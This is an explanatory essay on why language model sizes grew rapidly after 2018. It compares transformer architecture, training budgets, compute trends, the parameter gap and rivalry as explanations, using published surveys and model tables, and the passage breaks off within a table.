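# Why language models grew so fast after 2018

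## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which calculate these probabilities through long chains of multiplications and additions using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In 2018 the best-known language models had between 100 million and a few hundred million parameters. By the spring of 2022 the largest had 540 billion. The size of language models had taken a year and a half or more to double before 2018, but afterward it doubled every few months.

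In *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, Epoch AI's June 2021 survey of 139 machine-learning systems from 1952 onwards, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón offered three possible explanations for why language models grew so fast after 2018. The cause might have been purely social, as people realised that larger models had advantages. Researchers might have discovered architectures (general designs for a network) that gain more from added size, computation and data, the obvious candidate being the transformer of 2017. Or the cause might have been something else.

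Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón left the question open but favoured one answer. In the summary of their article they wrote that returns to scale "must have increased", meaning that a given increase in size, data or computation now improved a model more than before. A jump in size is not enough to show this. The same curve would appear with unchanged returns if developers had underrated large models for years and then stopped, or if they suddenly had ten times the money. The three also called their support for the jump weak, because they had picked systems by a subjective standard of notability and leaned towards large models built to test the limits of size.

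More than one of these answers can be true. A new architecture may have been an enabling cause, without which the growth could not have happened, while a change of mind or budget was the triggering cause, which set it off. "Something else" also covers many possible causes. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, wrote that more computing resources, large datasets and better software had fuelled the development of language models.

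### Parameters, tokens and pretraining

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. Each layer of the network multiplies the lists by tables of parameters and passes the results to the next layer. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them a little at a time. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of parameters in a transformer of the standard shape as about 12 × layers × width².

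GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, is an example. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues describe its 12 layers of width 768 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. These layers have 85 million parameters. The embedding, a lookup table that turns each of about 40,000 vocabulary entries into 768 numbers, adds 31 million. The total, 116 million, is close to the usual figure of 117 million.

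The lookup table can make parameter counts misleading, because each token uses only one row of it. Some older language models had high parameter counts because of such tables, which grow with the vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings from their count. Embeddings make up more than a quarter of the parameters in GPT-1 but well under one per cent of those in GPT-3, from 2020. The parameters that do most of the arithmetic therefore grew somewhat faster than the published totals.

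Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on unlabelled text. At each position the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that follows. Radford and colleagues pretrained a model on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it for a much shorter time on labelled examples of one task, such as answering exam questions. Across a set of language tasks, their model averaged 74.7 points with pretraining and 59.9 without it.

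Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a variant that selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Pretraining covered about 3.3 billion words, but repeating the fine-tuning runs took an hour or less on one of Google's specialised chips. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, dropped fine-tuning and put the instruction and a few worked examples into the text given to the model.

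### How an LSTM and a transformer process a sentence

Before the transformer, the main architecture for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time. Take the sentence "The dog that chased the cats was tired". The LSTM combines "The" with a blank starting state to produce a new state, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. It then combines that state with "dog" to produce the next. At each step, multipliers called gates set how much of the old state is kept and how much the new token adds. To predict "was" rather than "were", the model has to retain the information that the subject is "dog" through four further updates. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that training has to follow the sequence because each state is a nonlinear function of the one before. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes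 1,000 steps in order, even if more processors are available. Developers can train on many passages in parallel, but memory limits how many.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer has no running state. In each layer, every position gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies each query with the keys of the other positions, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and gives each position the weighted average of the values. The position that has to predict "was" can thus draw on "dog" directly. Each layer needs only the output of the layer below, which is already complete for every position, so a chip can compute the whole passage in a few large matrix multiplications. The layers still run in order, but their number (12 in GPT-1, 96 in GPT-3) does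 not depend on the length of the text. In training, the whole passage is known, so the model can predict every next token at once. A mask sets the weights on later positions to zero so that no prediction can use the token it is meant to predict. When the trained model writes new text, it must still go one token at a time, because the next token does not exist yet.

However, comparing all pairs of positions requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that a transformer layer needs less computation than a recurrent one only when the number of tokens is smaller than the layer's width. Convolutional networks, which look at a small window of neighbouring words, can also process all positions together, though they need several layers to connect distant ones. In the 2021 question, "scales better" can mean two things. It can mean that a transformer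 trains faster on many processors, which follows from its structure, or that it gains more accuracy from each added parameter, which can only be determined by measurement.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model, one in which every token passes through every parameter, a short formula gives a good estimate:

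C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, and is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the network takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

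GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The figure in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) is 3.14 × 10²³. The formula leaves out the computation for comparing positions with one another, which adds only about 1.4% at GPT-3's width and text length. The close match doesn't independently confirm the result, because published compute figures often come from the same kind of count. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, describes counting operations as the preferred method when a developer reports no figure. Even its "confident" estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction.

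The formula also shows that models trained with the same compute can differ in size. Google's dialogue model LaMDA has 137 billion parameters and was trained on 674 billion tokens, while DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists both at about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Why mixture-of-experts models break the comparison

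In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only one or a few of them. The model therefore has more total parameters than active parameters, which are the ones that process a given token. For an MoE model, N in 6ND is the number of active parameters. If a model had a trillion total parameters, 10 billion of them active, training it on 300 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a seventeenth of GPT-3's training compute, for a model nearly six times GPT-3's size.

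Real models of this kind appeared in the middle of the period. *Trillions of Parameters*, a review of 2021 by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists Google's Switch Transformer at 1.6 trillion parameters and WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, at 1.75 trillion. On a chart of total parameters that included them, size would seem to peak in 2021 and then fall by about two thirds. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón warned of this problem, and developers worded their claims to avoid it. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 only with earlier "non-sparse" models. Smith and colleagues called their model the largest "monolithic" one and added that it was unclear whether an MoE model would perform as well for its number of parameters.

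### The models from 2018 to 2022

At first, the dense models that mark the growth were close copies of one another at larger scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and data. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 NVIDIA chips. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020) announced one with 17 billion, and GPT-3 followed three months later.

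| Model | Developer | Paper or announcement | Parameters | Source of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | Usual figure; dimensions in Radford and colleagues |
| BERT (Large) | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | Devlin and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | OpenAI |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | Shoeybi and colleagues |
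| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Microsoft |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | Brown and colleagues |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | January 2022 | 530 billion | Smith and colleagues |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |

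Parameter counts grew by a factor of about 4,600, or 3.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), from GPT-1 to PaLM, in under four years. The growth was very uneven, with a tenfold increase in the three months between Turing-NLG and GPT-3, then a threefold increase over the next twenty-three months. Two entries in the table depend on a choice. BERT also came in a Base version of 110 million parameters, which Devlin and colleagues deliberately matched to GPT-1 in size. Some lists use that number, which makes it look as if models didn't grow during 2018. Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021, before Gopher, but the table uses the date of their paper.

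PaLM used roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-3 but had only three times as many parameters. By the formula, the rest of the increase came from training on more text, about 770 billion tokens compared with GPT-3's 300 billion.

### Two meanings of social adoption

The social answer, as Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón worded it, is that people learned that larger models were worth building. A developer who has learned this would build them even without competitors. Racing is a different motive, in which a developer may enlarge a model because a rival has just announced a bigger one and because a parameter count easily makes headlines, without any new reason to think the extra size is worth its cost.

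People writing at the time did not separate the two motives. When Microsoft introduced Turing-NLG, it cited the trend that larger models give better results and, in the same sentence, called the model the largest ever published. *Bigger is Better*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of that release, likened the field to "an arms race" between big companies, then said the key insight was that more parameters, data and compute are all better. *Trillions of Parameters* said in one sentence that well-funded companies were adding parameters both to improve performance and "to flex their muscles".

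These remarks are weak evidence of anyone's motives because they come from a company's publicity and from onlookers. Better evidence of learning would be results from experiments on model size that a developer had before paying for a large model. Better evidence of racing would be the timing of announcements, or models larger than the developer's own experiments justified. The motives are hard to separate in practice because a rival's success with a large model also shows that building larger models is worthwhile.

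## How much growth sped up, and what each explanation predicts

### The surveys of 2021 and 2022

In Epoch AI's 2021 survey, Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón estimated growth rates by eye from a chart. From 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018, model size doubled every 18 to 24 months in all the fields they covered. For language models after that point, the article gives the doubling time as 4 to 8 months in its summary but 3 to 5 months in its list of findings. The chart showed no similar change in growth around 2011 and 2012, when deep neural networks overtook older methods, so at least one large change in methods came without a change in how fast models grew.

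Growth rates are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. A doubling is 0.30 OOMs, so a quantity that grows by g OOMs a year doubles every 0.30 × 12/g = 3.6/g months. A doubling time of 18 to 24 months is therefore 0.2 to 0.15 OOMs a year, and a doubling time of 4 months is 0.9 OOMs a year.

A year later, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) replaced the estimate by eye with lines fitted to 238 systems. Each system had more than 1,000 citations, had widely accepted historical importance, improved the best result on a relevant benchmark, or was used in an important product such as a search engine. Villalobos and colleagues took only the largest model from each paper. They fitted one straight line to the logarithm of size against date for the years up to 2018 and another for the years after, so the slope of each line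 is a growth rate. Among the 109 earlier systems, model size grew by 0.1 OOMs a year, doubling every 39.1 months. Among the 129 later ones, it grew by 0.9 OOMs a year, doubling every 4.2 months. Their summary of the same work on Epoch AI's website gives 237 systems and doubling times of 39.7 and 4.0 months, so the last digit of these figures means little.

Two other groups measured only the recent period. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) estimated that the leading language models grew roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity of computing hardware took four years to grow tenfold. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues fitted a line to leading transformers from 2018 to 2022, excluding the very large systems that recommend products or posts, and found 410-fold growth every two years.

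| Source | Systems | Period | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2021 survey | All fields | 2000 to 2016–2018 | 0.15 to 0.2 | 18 to 24 months |
| Epoch AI, 2021 survey | Language models | 2016–2018 to 2021 | 0.45 to 0.9, or 0.7 to 1.2 | 4 to 8 months, or 3 to 5 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues | All fields | 1952 to 2018 | 0.1 | 39.1 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues | All fields | 2018 to 2022 | 0.9 | 4.2 months |
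| *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* | Leading language models | About 2018 to 2021 | 1.0 | 3.6 months |
| Gholami and colleagues | Leading transformers | 2018 to 2022 | 1.3 | 2.8 months |

The highest growth rates come from the narrowest samples. A chart of leading models includes only the few developers who were trying to build the largest one, while Villalobos and colleagues also counted models notable for a new technique or for their results in a less common language. Growth accelerated in all the estimates, but by different amounts.

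### Choices that change the size of the break

How much growth sped up after 2018 depends on the baseline. The 2022 paper's early trend line covers 66 years, from systems with about ten parameters to systems with about 30 million. About 80% of the dataset dates from after 2010, so only about 50 systems represent the six decades before that. Measured against this line, size grew about nine times as fast after 2018 as before. Measured against the 2021 survey's estimate for the years since 2000, the same post-2018 growth was only four to six times as fast.

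The later line also fits its data poorly. R², the share of the variation in log size explained by date, is 0.62 before 2018 and 0.31 after. Models of very different sizes were appearing at the same time. Villalobos and colleagues report a narrow interval for the later growth rate, 0.9 to 1.0 OOMs a year, but the textbook formula for a line through 129 independent points with this R² gives a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.1, or doubling times of three to five and a half months. Even the bottom of that range is far above any estimate for the years before 2018.

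Both lines combine all fields, and only 71 of the 238 systems are language models. If the mix shifts towards a field with larger models, the line gets steeper even when no single field is growing faster. Earlier work had dated an acceleration in training compute to 2015, about three years before the one in model size. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that interest had since shifted to language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. This shift can't explain the whole acceleration, because they also found one when they fitted language models separately.

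They removed one point by hand, the large version of Word2Vec, a system that represents words as lists of numbers. It had around 10 billion parameters in 2014. They treated it as an outlier because it is a word embedding, a lookup table of the kind that inflates parameter counts. Excluding it is sensible, but it greatly changes the picture. With Word2Vec on the chart, none of the models from GPT-1 to Megatron-LM would have set a record, and the growth of 2018 and 2019 would look like language models catching up to a size reached in 2014.

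Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models can move the break in the same way. In January 2017, before the transformer existed, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues built models with up to 137 billion parameters by placing an MoE layer between layers of an LSTM (*Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, 2017). GPT-3, more than three years later, had only 28% more total parameters. But most of the MoE models' parameters were inactive for any given word. One version had 4.3 billion parameters outside its embedding and output layers but needed only about 9 million multiply-and-add steps per word, while the best earlier LSTM had 151 million parameters and needed 151 million steps. A chart of active parameters therefore has no spike in 2017. Among the largest language models after 2020, MoE models have the opposite effect. Two early ones from Google, GShard and Switch Transformer, make size appear to fall, and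 Villalobos and colleagues found a flat line once they removed them.

The measured growth rate also depends on the start and end dates. GPT-3 came out 23 months after GPT-1 and 23 months before PaLM, which was released in April 2022. The size of the largest dense models doubled about every 2.2 months between GPT-1 and GPT-3, then about every 14 months between GPT-3 and PaLM. The second rate is not much faster than the one the 2021 survey found for the years before the break. A single trend line with a doubling time of four months averages these two periods together. Measuring over a longer period lowers the average further. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes growth of more than three OOMs over roughly five years, or a little over 0.6 OOMs a year, though the upper end of its range relies on reported sizes that developers have not confirmed.

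Finally, all these samples include only models that someone considered important. A model published in 2021 had little time to collect 1,000 citations by 2022, so it was more likely to qualify by setting a record. In language generation after GPT-3, setting a record usually required a very large model. Villalobos and colleagues quickly classified systems from their abstracts and found that 11 of the 14 language systems above 70 billion parameters were notable for a best result of some kind. Smaller models from those years that set no records are missing from the data, which probably makes the later growth look steeper than it was across the whole field.

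Epoch AI's current database accepts models with at least 5,000 citations, where the 2022 paper required 1,000. It also accepts models that cost more than a million dollars to train, or more than 1% of the cost of the most expensive model if that is higher. Larger models cost more to train, so this rule favours them. Coverage is also uneven, with 1,801 language models since 2018 but only 131 from 2010 to 2018. Repeating the measurement with today's data therefore means using a different kind of sample from the 2022 paper's. Errors in individual sizes are a smaller worry for the years up to 2022, because readers can usually calculate a model's size from the description of its architecture. But for some recent models, which it labels "speculative", Our World in Data reports bounds of a factor of 31 in either direction.

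### The parameter gap

Derek Jones noticed in March 2022 that hardly any models had between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. He published the plot in Shape of Code's *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models* (2022) and attributed the gap to custom-built computers with more memory. The gap began with a single step from Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Google's FLAN, DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective EleutherAI, later narrowed it from both sides. By mid-2022 it ran from 20 billion to 70 billion parameters, or 0.54 orders of magnitude.

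Villalobos and colleagues doubted that a single trend line describes the years after 2018 because of the gap. When they fitted the two groups separately, the 102 systems below the gap grew by 0.5 OOMs a year, doubling every 8 months, and the 27 above it showed no trend (R² 0.00). On this reading, the acceleration was a moderate rise in growth among ordinary models plus a separate group of very large models that appeared in 2020 and then stayed about the same size. They warned that splitting a small sample by both date and size risks overfitting, or finding patterns in noise.

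Sorting systems by size and then measuring how size grows makes growth look slower. A family of models that grew from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters would leave the lower group as soon as it crossed the size cutoff, so the lower group could never show the full rise. The rate of 0.5 OOMs a year therefore probably understates how fast developers were enlarging their models. Even so, it is more than twice the highest estimate for the years before 2018, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the largest models alone.

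Villalobos and colleagues tested by simulation whether the gap could be an accident. They assumed that size follows

log(s) = βt + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

where s is size, t is the date, β is a constant growth rate and ε is random scatter around the trend. They estimated β and σ² from the real systems. The computer then drew 238 artificial systems with the same dates as the real ones and recorded the widest empty band of sizes that had at least ten systems on either side. After 10,000 repetitions, they compared the real gap with the artificial ones and estimated that a gap as wide as the real one had a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

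That number has a wide margin of error. A single success in 10,000 repetitions would already be 1 in 10,000, so the simulation can show that the probability is very small but can't measure 1 in 100,000 by counting. More importantly, the systems above the gap are all either language models or part of a mixed category that includes speech, drawing and multimodal systems. The probability is 0.23 for the mixed category alone, which could easily be chance, and 0.02 for language models alone. Wide gaps turn up by accident more often among 71 points than among 238. For a question about language models, 0.02 is the relevant figure, and it is suggestive but not conclusive.

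The simulation also rests on assumptions that don't hold well:

- It has one growth rate for the whole period, although the same paper reports that growth became about nine times as fast in 2018. It is hard to tell whether this makes the gap look more or less surprising.
- It treats each model as an independent draw. In reality developers looked at one another's models. Meta's OPT-175B and a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience collaboration was training in 2022 match GPT-3's size almost exactly, and such imitation produces clusters and therefore gaps.
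- It requires ten systems on each side. Only 12 of the 71 language models lie above the gap, so the result for language would change if a few of them had missed the notability standard.
- Jones saw the gap before anyone tested for it. Searching each simulation for the widest gap at any size corrects for where the gap happened to be, but not for the other odd patterns that could have caught someone's eye.

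The band is also not quite empty. The rule of taking only the largest model from each paper leaves out a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a model from the Korean company Naver. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic didn't meet the notability standard. Still, few developers chose a size in this range for their main model, and that needs explaining. Villalobos and colleagues also found a gap in training compute, though a smaller one, so there was probably a real divide between expensive and cheap projects. A gradual rise in budgets or in returns to scale would not by itself produce such a divide. The leading explanations, limits on chip memory and the wish to beat GPT-3, both involve a threshold.

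### Why the curve cannot identify the cause

Two different explanations fit the growth curve equally well. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* credits the transformer's parallel processing with "unlocking training at unprecedented scale". Gholami and colleagues credit the supply of unlabelled training text together with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as size, data or compute grows.

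The possible causes of the faster growth arrived close together. The transformer appeared in June 2017. GPT-1 and BERT showed the value of pretraining on unlabelled text in 2018, Megatron-LM spread one model over hundreds of chips in 2019, and Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020. The growth curve has only one clear bend, which the 2021 survey could date only to between 2016 and 2018. With several possible causes so close to that bend, it is easy to match any of them to its timing.

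In January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues wrote that their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. They were working with LSTMs and already held that larger models gave much better results when there was enough data. They considered computation the obstacle. An ordinary model uses every parameter on every example, so the computation needed for training rises roughly with the square of the scale when size and data grow together, and they thought computers were not improving fast enough to keep up. This counts against the idea that nobody had realised the advantages of size before 2018, but it is evidence about only one group at Google, and those who controlled the largest budgets may not have agreed.

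Causes also influence one another. Suppose a developer keeps enlarging a model until the next million dollars buys an improvement worth less than a million dollars. A new architecture that makes each increase in size more valuable will lead the developer to spend more. Anyone who then compares size with spending will find that spending accounts for almost all the growth, even though the architecture caused the extra spending. Comparing only developers with equal budgets doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out the architecture's effect on budgets. Spending also affects architecture, since a richer laboratory can pay for the engineering and experiments that lead to better designs.

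The number of independent decisions was also small, and a line fitted through more than a hundred systems hides how much the growth depended on a few people's judgement. Of the nine models from GPT-1 to PaLM that mark the growth of dense models, OpenAI built three, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind built three, and Microsoft and NVIDIA built the other three between them. OpenAI's decision to make GPT-3 ten times as large as Turing-NLG accounts for one of the 3.7 OOMs. If OpenAI had chosen 40 billion parameters instead, the curve would have had a different shape, even with the same chips, architecture and supply of text.

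### Enabling and triggering causes

A cause of the growth could be an enabling cause, which made it possible, or a triggering cause, which set it off. The transformer was an enabling cause if language models could not have reached hundreds of billions of parameters without it. It was the triggering cause if the growth would have started two years earlier had Google published it two years earlier. If developers would still have waited for cheaper chips or convincing experiments, the transformer did not determine when the growth started, even if it was necessary.

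A triggering cause has to come shortly before the change, but an enabling cause can exist for years beforehand, so a long delay isn't evidence against it. When growth needs several conditions, the last to arrive will look like the trigger, even if it was no more important than the others.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about things other than the growth curve. The table treats each explanation as if it were the only cause.

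| Explanation | Timing | Older architectures | Other fields | Size relative to compute | When beliefs about the best size change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training budgets | Compute speeds up before size or together with it | LSTMs grow as fast if they get the same money | Any field that gets the money speeds up | Size and compute rise together in a steady ratio | Size keeps rising as long as budgets do |
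| Better returns from the transformer | Growth starts soon after 2017, in transformers | LSTMs gain much less from added size | Fields speed up when they adopt the transformer | A larger share of compute goes into size | Little happens while measured returns stay the same |
| Plentiful unlabelled text | Growth follows the use of large web collections | LSTMs also grow on the same text | Fields that depend on labelled data stay behind | Size rises along with the number of training tokens | Growth slows only when text runs short |
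| Better chips and software | Jumps follow new chips and new ways to split a model | LSTMs benefit less, because they work through text in order | Fields that use the same chips speed up too | Memory limits size separately from compute | Size stays at whatever the hardware allows |
| Belief in the returns to scale | Growth follows convincing experiments on size | Larger LSTMs would have been worth building earlier | Fields speed up as the belief reaches them | Size can rise faster than compute | Size changes quickly, even while budgets rise |
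| Rivalry | Large models follow a rival's announcement | Any architecture will do if it sets a record | Only fields with a public contest over size speed up | Size exceeds what a developer's own experiments support | Size stays high as long as it brings prestige |

Older architectures provide a clearer test of these explanations than timing does. If only mistaken beliefs held size back, an LSTM with several billion parameters would have been a good investment in 2016, and developers failed to make it. The same LSTM would have been a waste of money if the transformer raised the returns to scale. Researchers can test this by training both architectures at several sizes on the same text. The transformer also trains faster on many chips, so comparing the two at equal compute may favour the LSTM more than comparing them at equal cost or training time.

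Comparing growth in model size with growth in training compute helps separate the effect of larger budgets from developers' choices. Since training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer with a hundred times as much compute can enlarge the model a hundredfold and keep the amount of text the same, or increase both tenfold. A larger budget explains the increase in compute, but not how developers divided it between model size and text. Gholami and colleagues found that training compute grew 750-fold every two years from 2018 to 2022, while model size grew 410-fold. The comparison is rough because the two fits cover somewhat different sets of models, but it suggests that nearly all the extra compute went into larger models rather than more text.

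The closest thing to an experiment is a period when budgets keep rising but developers change their minds about the best model size. If they conclude that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better, the budget explanation still predicts that models will keep growing, though perhaps more slowly. The belief explanation predicts that models will stop growing, or even shrink, as soon as developers can act on that conclusion. The rivalry explanation predicts a delay, because a developer that privately prefers a smaller model may keep publishing larger ones while customers and journalists compare parameter counts.

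## Training budgets and their division between size and data

Training compute began growing faster several years before model size did, which is consistent with larger budgets causing the growth of language models. But if budgets alone were the cause, the ratio of model size to compute should have stayed steady, and it changed around 2018.

### When training compute sped up

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), published a month before GPT-1, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez based the analysis on 15 systems. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind released in 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

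*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiled data on 123 systems and found two changes in the growth of training compute, neither in 2018. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as chips improved. After 2010, as deep neural networks spread, it doubled about every six months. In late 2015, companies began to train a separate group of very large systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. These used 10 to 100 times as much compute as systems on the existing trend, but their compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

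The break in 2015 is the less certain of the two. Sevilla and colleagues picked the very large systems by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. The group contains only about 20 systems, and they wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. The distinction does help explain OpenAI's faster figure. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single trend line to all their systems from 2012 to 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months, partly because the very large runs at the end of the period made the line steeper.

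| Source | Systems | Period | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest training runs | 2012 to 2018 | 1.1 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All | 1952 to 2010 | 0.2 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All but the very large | 2010 to 2022 | 0.6 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large | Late 2015 to 2022 | 0.4 | 9.9 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Language | 2009 to 2022 | 0.7 | 4.8 months |
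| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 0.7 | 5.2 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated set of estimates, and corresponds to growth of 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The rate hardly depends on which recent models are sampled. Epoch AI found growth of 4x to 5x a year for notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the best models of leading companies.

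Compute growth did not accelerate in 2018. Sevilla and colleagues estimated it at 1.0 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from September 2012 to December 2017, and 0.8 from then until February 2022. The margins of error are wide (0.6 to 1.3 and 0.5 to 1.1), but there is no sign of a rise. Meanwhile, growth in model size rose from between 0.1 and 0.2 OOMs a year to 0.9. Sevilla and colleagues described the compute trend for language models alone as fairly consistent over time, although a change in the growth rate could easily go undetected in a sample of 36 models.

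For most of the 2010s, training compute grew quickly while model size grew slowly. This can happen when networks train on more examples, make more passes over the same examples, or use each parameter more often per example. An image network, for instance, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. After 2018, a much larger share of the new compute went into adding parameters.

### Higher spending and cheaper computation

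Compute grows when developers spend more and when each dollar buys more. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the spending on 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the top ten in training compute at its release. For each training run, they counted the cost of electricity and the value that the chips, servers and network lost during the run, rather than the full purchase price, because developers reuse their machines afterward. Chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues estimated that improvement at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after one year.

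By this measure, the cost of a frontier training run rose 2.4x a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x), or 0.38 OOMs a year. A simpler calculation from cloud rental prices gave 2.5x. Since frontier compute grew by 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs a year, higher spending accounts for somewhat more than half of that growth.

Better chips, at 0.14 OOMs a year, explain only part of the remainder. That figure covers only calculations with 32-bit numbers, so it leaves out the gain from chips that calculate faster with less precise numbers. The compute and cost estimates also come from somewhat different sets of models. Epoch AI's current estimates are more consistent. Training costs rise 3.5x a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x, close to the estimated 5x a year for compute. By these estimates, spending accounts for about three quarters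 of the growth in compute.

Cheaper computation alone could not have produced the large models. With compute per dollar growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a constant budget would have bought 3.6 times as much compute in 2022 as in 2018, while the largest dense models grew 4,600-fold in size.

Part of the extra spending paid for longer use of the same machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems rose 1.9x a year from 2019 to 2025, while the cost of training runs rose 2.4x a year. It cited estimates that runs were getting 1.4x longer each year, which is enough to explain the difference, since 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.7. Rising staff costs, which the paper also cites, can't explain it because the 2.4x figure covers only hardware and energy. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* names larger clusters of chips as the most important driver of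 compute growth since 2018. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth among the ten leading models at any time and 48% among the top five, with longer training and faster chips making up the rest.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments, at about $4 million. Their estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was $90 million. These figures understate how much money a developer must commit, because it needs access to the whole cluster before training can start. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, although the final training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and energy.

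Some companies were spending such sums before language models required them. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II) in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. They also cite Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was almost three years older.

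Compute for language models could therefore grow much faster than compute for AI as a whole. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1. It almost certainly trained on more tokens too, because GPT-1 would have needed more than 300 passes through its 7,000 books, assuming 100,000 words each, to reach GPT-3's 300 billion. OpenAI's compute for its main language model thus rose at least 1,500-fold in 23 months, or 1.7 OOMs a year, more than twice the general trend. This supports a narrower version of the budget explanation, in which spending on language models caught up with existing spending on game-playing programs, rather than one in which AI developers as a group suddenly had more money in 2018.

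### Where the extra compute went

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so its growth in orders of magnitude is the growth in parameters plus the growth in tokens. The table applies this to three successors of GPT-3. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the sizes and token counts for Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG.

| From GPT-3 to | Parameters | Tokens | Compute by the formula | Share of compute growth that went into size |
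|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.6x | 1.0x | 1.6x | 100% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 3.0x | 0.9x | 2.7x | 110% |
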